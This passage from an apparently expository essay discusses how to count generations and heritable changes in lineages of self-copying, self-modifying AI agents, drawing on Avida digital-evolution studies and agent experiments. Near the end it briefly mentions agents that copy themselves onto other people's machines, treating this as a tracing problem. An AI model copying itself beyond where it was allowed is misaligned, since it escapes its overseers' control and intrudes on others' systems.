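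Copies inherit mistakes in the same way. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target, and find that learning and search take the lineage to that target as quickly as they would to the right one. Selection can still correct the error if some individuals have the right behaviour, but it may be very slow. If the target in their example were 0.55 instead of 0.6, the rare lineage's advantage would soon fall from 0.081 to about 0.005 per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, it would then need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

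## How many generations does one lineage contain under each definition?

Take an invented line of five Clerks, A to E:

1. The firm copies A exactly to make B.
2. B edits its memory five times, and the firm then copies B's whole folder to make C.
3. C fine-tunes itself once, overwriting its weights, and the firm copies it to make D.
4. The firm duplicates D's folder, edits the scaffold in the duplicate and starts E from it.
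5. E works out a better way to read one supplier's bills but never writes it down, and loses it at the next restart.

Suppose A files 60 per cent of invoices correctly and E files 80 per cent. The last column of the table shows that 20-point gain divided by the number of generations under each definition.

| What counts as a generation | Events between A and E | Number | Gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
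| A copy event | A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E | 4 | 5 points |
| A copy that starts out different from how its parent started | B to C, C to D, D to E | 3 | 6.7 points |
| A copy that the copying itself changed | D to E | 1 | 20 points |
| A lasting heritable change | Five memory edits, one fine-tuning run, one scaffold edit | 7 | 2.9 points |
| A change to the weights | C's fine-tuning run | 1 | 20 points |

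The fastest rate is seven times the slowest, although the agents and the gain are the same in every row. Two definitions also give the same number but count different events, one during the creation of E and the other during C's lifetime.

The table omits what E learned in context, because no copy will have it. That learning could still distort the measured gain: if the firm tests E on the afternoon of its discovery, E might score 83 per cent, but the extra three points will disappear at the restart. The firm should test each agent as it starts to measure the lineage.

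### Two meanings of "exact copy"

C was identical to B when the firm copied B, but it differed from B's first-day state by five memory edits. Three of the four copies in this line are exact if we compare each copy with its parent at the time of copying, but only one is exact if we compare each with its parent's starting state.

The first comparison tests the copying procedure and would catch a script that drops rules. The second measures how much the lineage changed between one agent's start and the next agent's start, whether through learning or copying. When the Price equation includes two measurements of each parent, the first comparison gives the copying term, and the second combines copying with learning.

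### Births and changes in digital evolution

Biologists who study evolution in self-copying programs have long counted births and changes separately. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) traced complete lines of descent in Avida, a digital world populated by such programs. An Avida organism is a loop of instructions that copies itself one instruction at a time and sometimes makes mistakes. The ancestor had 50 instructions. Based on the error rates, each of its copies would have had 0.225 mutations on average, so about four in five should have been exact.

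The researchers define *phylogenetic depth* as the number of generations in a line in which the offspring's genome differed from its parent's, so an exact copy adds a generation but no depth. In the population they studied most closely, the most common type at the end had a depth of 344, after what they call "many thousands" of generations. If organisms had kept reproducing at the ancestor's speed, the run would have lasted 15,873 generations, and the genome would have changed in about one generation in 46 on this line. That ratio is rough, because later organisms may have reproduced faster or slower than the ancestor.

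Depth also differs from the number of mutations. Of the first 111 changed generations, 103 brought one mutation, six brought two and two brought three, for a total of 121. For the Clerks, the figures are four births, three changed births and seven changes. Avida's mutations arise when an organism copies its genome or divides, so a parent still has its original genome when it copies itself, and "exact copy" has only one meaning.

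An experiment by Lenski and colleagues gives a good reason not to count only the changes that help, because that count would leave out a step on which a later function depended. Organisms received extra processing time for performing logic functions. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of ones and zeros and marks every place where they match. It first appeared at step 111 on the line of descent. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Step 110 cut fitness by more than half, yet when the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism with EQU, the organism could no longer perform the function.

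Many generations don't guarantee that a complex function will evolve. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations where simpler functions were also rewarded, at depths between 51 and 721. It never evolved in another 50 populations where only EQU was rewarded. Those populations had faster generations and tried more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million, but selection had no simpler functions to preserve along the way.

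*Interpreting the Tape of Life*, by Dolson, Lalejini and colleagues, describes a general method that treats a lineage as a sequence of states and lets the researcher decide what a state is. Its example lineage has a length of eight if the states are individuals, four if they are successive genotypes, three if they are successive phenotypes (the traits that an organism shows) and two if they are states of one particular trait. These lengths count states, not the steps between them, so the line from A to E would have a length of five counted in individuals and four counted in different starting sets of files.

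They recommend counting individuals where organisms reproduce at their own pace, because a lineage with more generations over the same time has replicated faster. They also distinguish the number of times a lineage changes from the number of different states it passes through. In one of their Avida environments, the rewards alternated between two functions, and successful lineages changed phenotype often but had few different phenotypes. A line of Clerks that adds a rule every January and deletes it every July would make 20 changes in ten years but have only two states.

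Dolson and colleagues also suggest a way to handle organisms with two parents, which is to trace each part of the genome separately, since each part comes from only one of them. This suits agents well even when they have one parent. Over the same four copies, the Clerks' memory changed five times, their scaffold once and their weights once. (It doesn't work for weights made by averaging two models, because every number then comes from both parents.)

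### Rounds that AI researchers call generations

In experiments on AI agents, a "generation" is often a round of the procedure. Pilgrim and colleagues sensibly describe their markets in rounds, because only a few of the 20 agents were replaced in each. The average was 1.99 per round in the market that charged per token and 0.74 in the market with fines. Over 25 rounds, the number of population turnovers was

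**25 × 1.99 / 20 ≈ 2.5** in the token market, and

**25 × 0.74 / 20 ≈ 0.9** in the market with fines.

In the neutral condition, turnover also gives the average number of generations. Because removals and the choice of parents were random, a new agent was on average one step further from the founders than the agent it replaced, so each replacement raised the population's average by a twentieth of a generation. After 50 replacements, two per round, the average agent was about 2.5 generations from a founder. In the two markets, turnover is only a guide, because the program chose parents by profit, and profitable agents may have been more or fewer steps from the founders than the rest. The number of generations in a single line could in principle range from zero, if the founder survived to the end, to 25, if there was one in every round.

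The reported speed depends heavily on the unit. In the market with fines, accuracy rose by 57 points, which is 2.3 points per round or about 62 per turnover.

Pilgrim and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which, for ten "generations", agents played a game about giving. The better-performing half of each generation survived into the next, so an agent in the tenth could have been present since the first. New agents devised their strategies after getting advice from the survivors, which makes it hard to name any one survivor as the parent.

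In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one generation can contain several steps of descent. The agents write mathematical proofs, which a program called Lean checks. In each of 15 generations, the system adds up to three new agents to an archive. It chooses parents from the whole archive, including new agents as soon as it has tested them, so the first agent of a generation can be the parent of the second and the grandparent of the third.

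An agent from generation 15 could therefore be as many as 45 steps of descent from the original agent, or only one if the original was its parent. The best agent in that generation solved 45.1 per cent of a separate set of test problems, up from 12.7 per cent for the original. That is a gain of 2.2 percentage points per generation as Li and colleagues count them, but the gain per step of descent could be anywhere from 0.7 to 32.4 points. The agent's name, c144, doesn't show how many steps there were, because the system numbers every attempt to make an agent, including those it rejected. Counting the steps would have to start from the family tree in their paper.

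Any such average also hides uneven progress. An agent from generation 2 solved 38.9 per cent of the problems, while one from generation 9 solved 11.9 per cent.

Counting rounds is still useful for showing other researchers how long the procedure ran and roughly how much computing it needed, as is counting iterations of the Darwin Gödel Machine or Lo and Zhao's "improvement cycles".

### Matching the count to the question

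Copy events are the right unit for measuring growth in numbers, whether or not the copies differ from their parents. But the length of one line doesn't determine the size of the population. With four copy events between A and E, there could be five Clerks or thousands, depending on how many other copies each agent made and how many the firm deleted.

Copy events are also the right unit for selection among existing variants, since exact copying was enough to spread the rule about printer's bills.

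Measuring the supply of new variants means counting heritable changes across the whole population. In Avida, about a fifth of the ancestor's offspring should have carried a mutation, but only about one generation in 46 on the winning line introduced one. Much of the difference is presumably due to harmful mutants, which seldom leave lasting descendants. A firm that wants to know how many new variants its Clerks produce must therefore count the edits made by Clerks it later deleted, as well as those in the surviving line.

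Weight changes matter for traits that depend on the weights. If the firm asks whether Clerk's basic ability to read handwriting changed between A and E, the fine-tuning run is the obvious place to look, and the five memory edits are probably irrelevant.

Counting copies that start out different from how their parents started is less useful for agents than for Avida organisms, because the number depends on when the firm makes its copies. Suppose that the firm had copied the agent after each of the five memory edits instead of waiting for the last. The final agent would have exactly the same files as E, but some of the counts would differ:

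| Count | One copy after five edits | A copy after every edit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy events | 4 | 8 |
| Copies that start out different from how their parent started | 3 | 7 |
| Lasting heritable changes | 7 | 7 |

The four extra copies matter because they gave selection four more opportunities to act. The lineage acquired the same seven changes either way.

### One number or two?

Biologists can often use a single count of generations because they can estimate the number of mutations from it. At the mutation rate of *E. coli*, a line that has gone through 10,000 generations should have about ten new mutations, ignoring selection. Agents have no comparable rate, so the number of changes can't be estimated from the number of copies, or the reverse. A lineage can go through a thousand copies without a change, or through four copies with seven changes.

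It therefore seems better to report both counts, as "four generations and seven heritable changes". The second number has no natural unit, so two firms that count changes by different rules can compare only their generations. A typical mutation in Avida alters one instruction. C's fine-tuning run counts as one change, though it may have shifted billions of weights, and B's five edits would have counted as one if B had saved them together. If B's fifth edit had undone its fourth, it would also be unclear whether either was a lasting change. A count of changes is only informative with a stated rule, such as one change per saved edit, and preferably with separate totals for memory, scaffold and weights.

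Generations are easier to define than changes but can be harder to recover afterwards. A and B have identical files, so nobody could tell from the files alone that the first copy event took place. Digital evolution researchers have traditionally avoided this problem by recording every birth centrally. Moreno, Dolson and Ofria, in *Hereditary Stratigraphy*, explain that such a record is hard to maintain across many computers, and propose adding annotations to each genome from which researchers can later infer ancestry. *Trust, but Verify* (2026) reports a similar difficulty on a single large chip, where organisms migrate between parts of the chip and researchers estimate their history by reconstructing it. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Dolson (2024), in *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications*, suggest that such tracing could extend to computer viruses.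 It would be equally useful for agents that copy themselves onto other people's machines.

Counting generations takes much less information than building a full family tree. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) reports that 20,212 cell generations preceded one of its digital specimens, even though the study did not track ancestry perfectly. A firm could have its copying script give every new Clerk a number one higher than its parent's. Strictly, no copy would then be exact, but the number needn't affect how a Clerk files. The script could also compare the parent's folder with a snapshot from the day the parent started and log the differences. This comparison would miss any edit the parent had already reversed, so a complete count of changes would need a log of every edit as the agent saves it.
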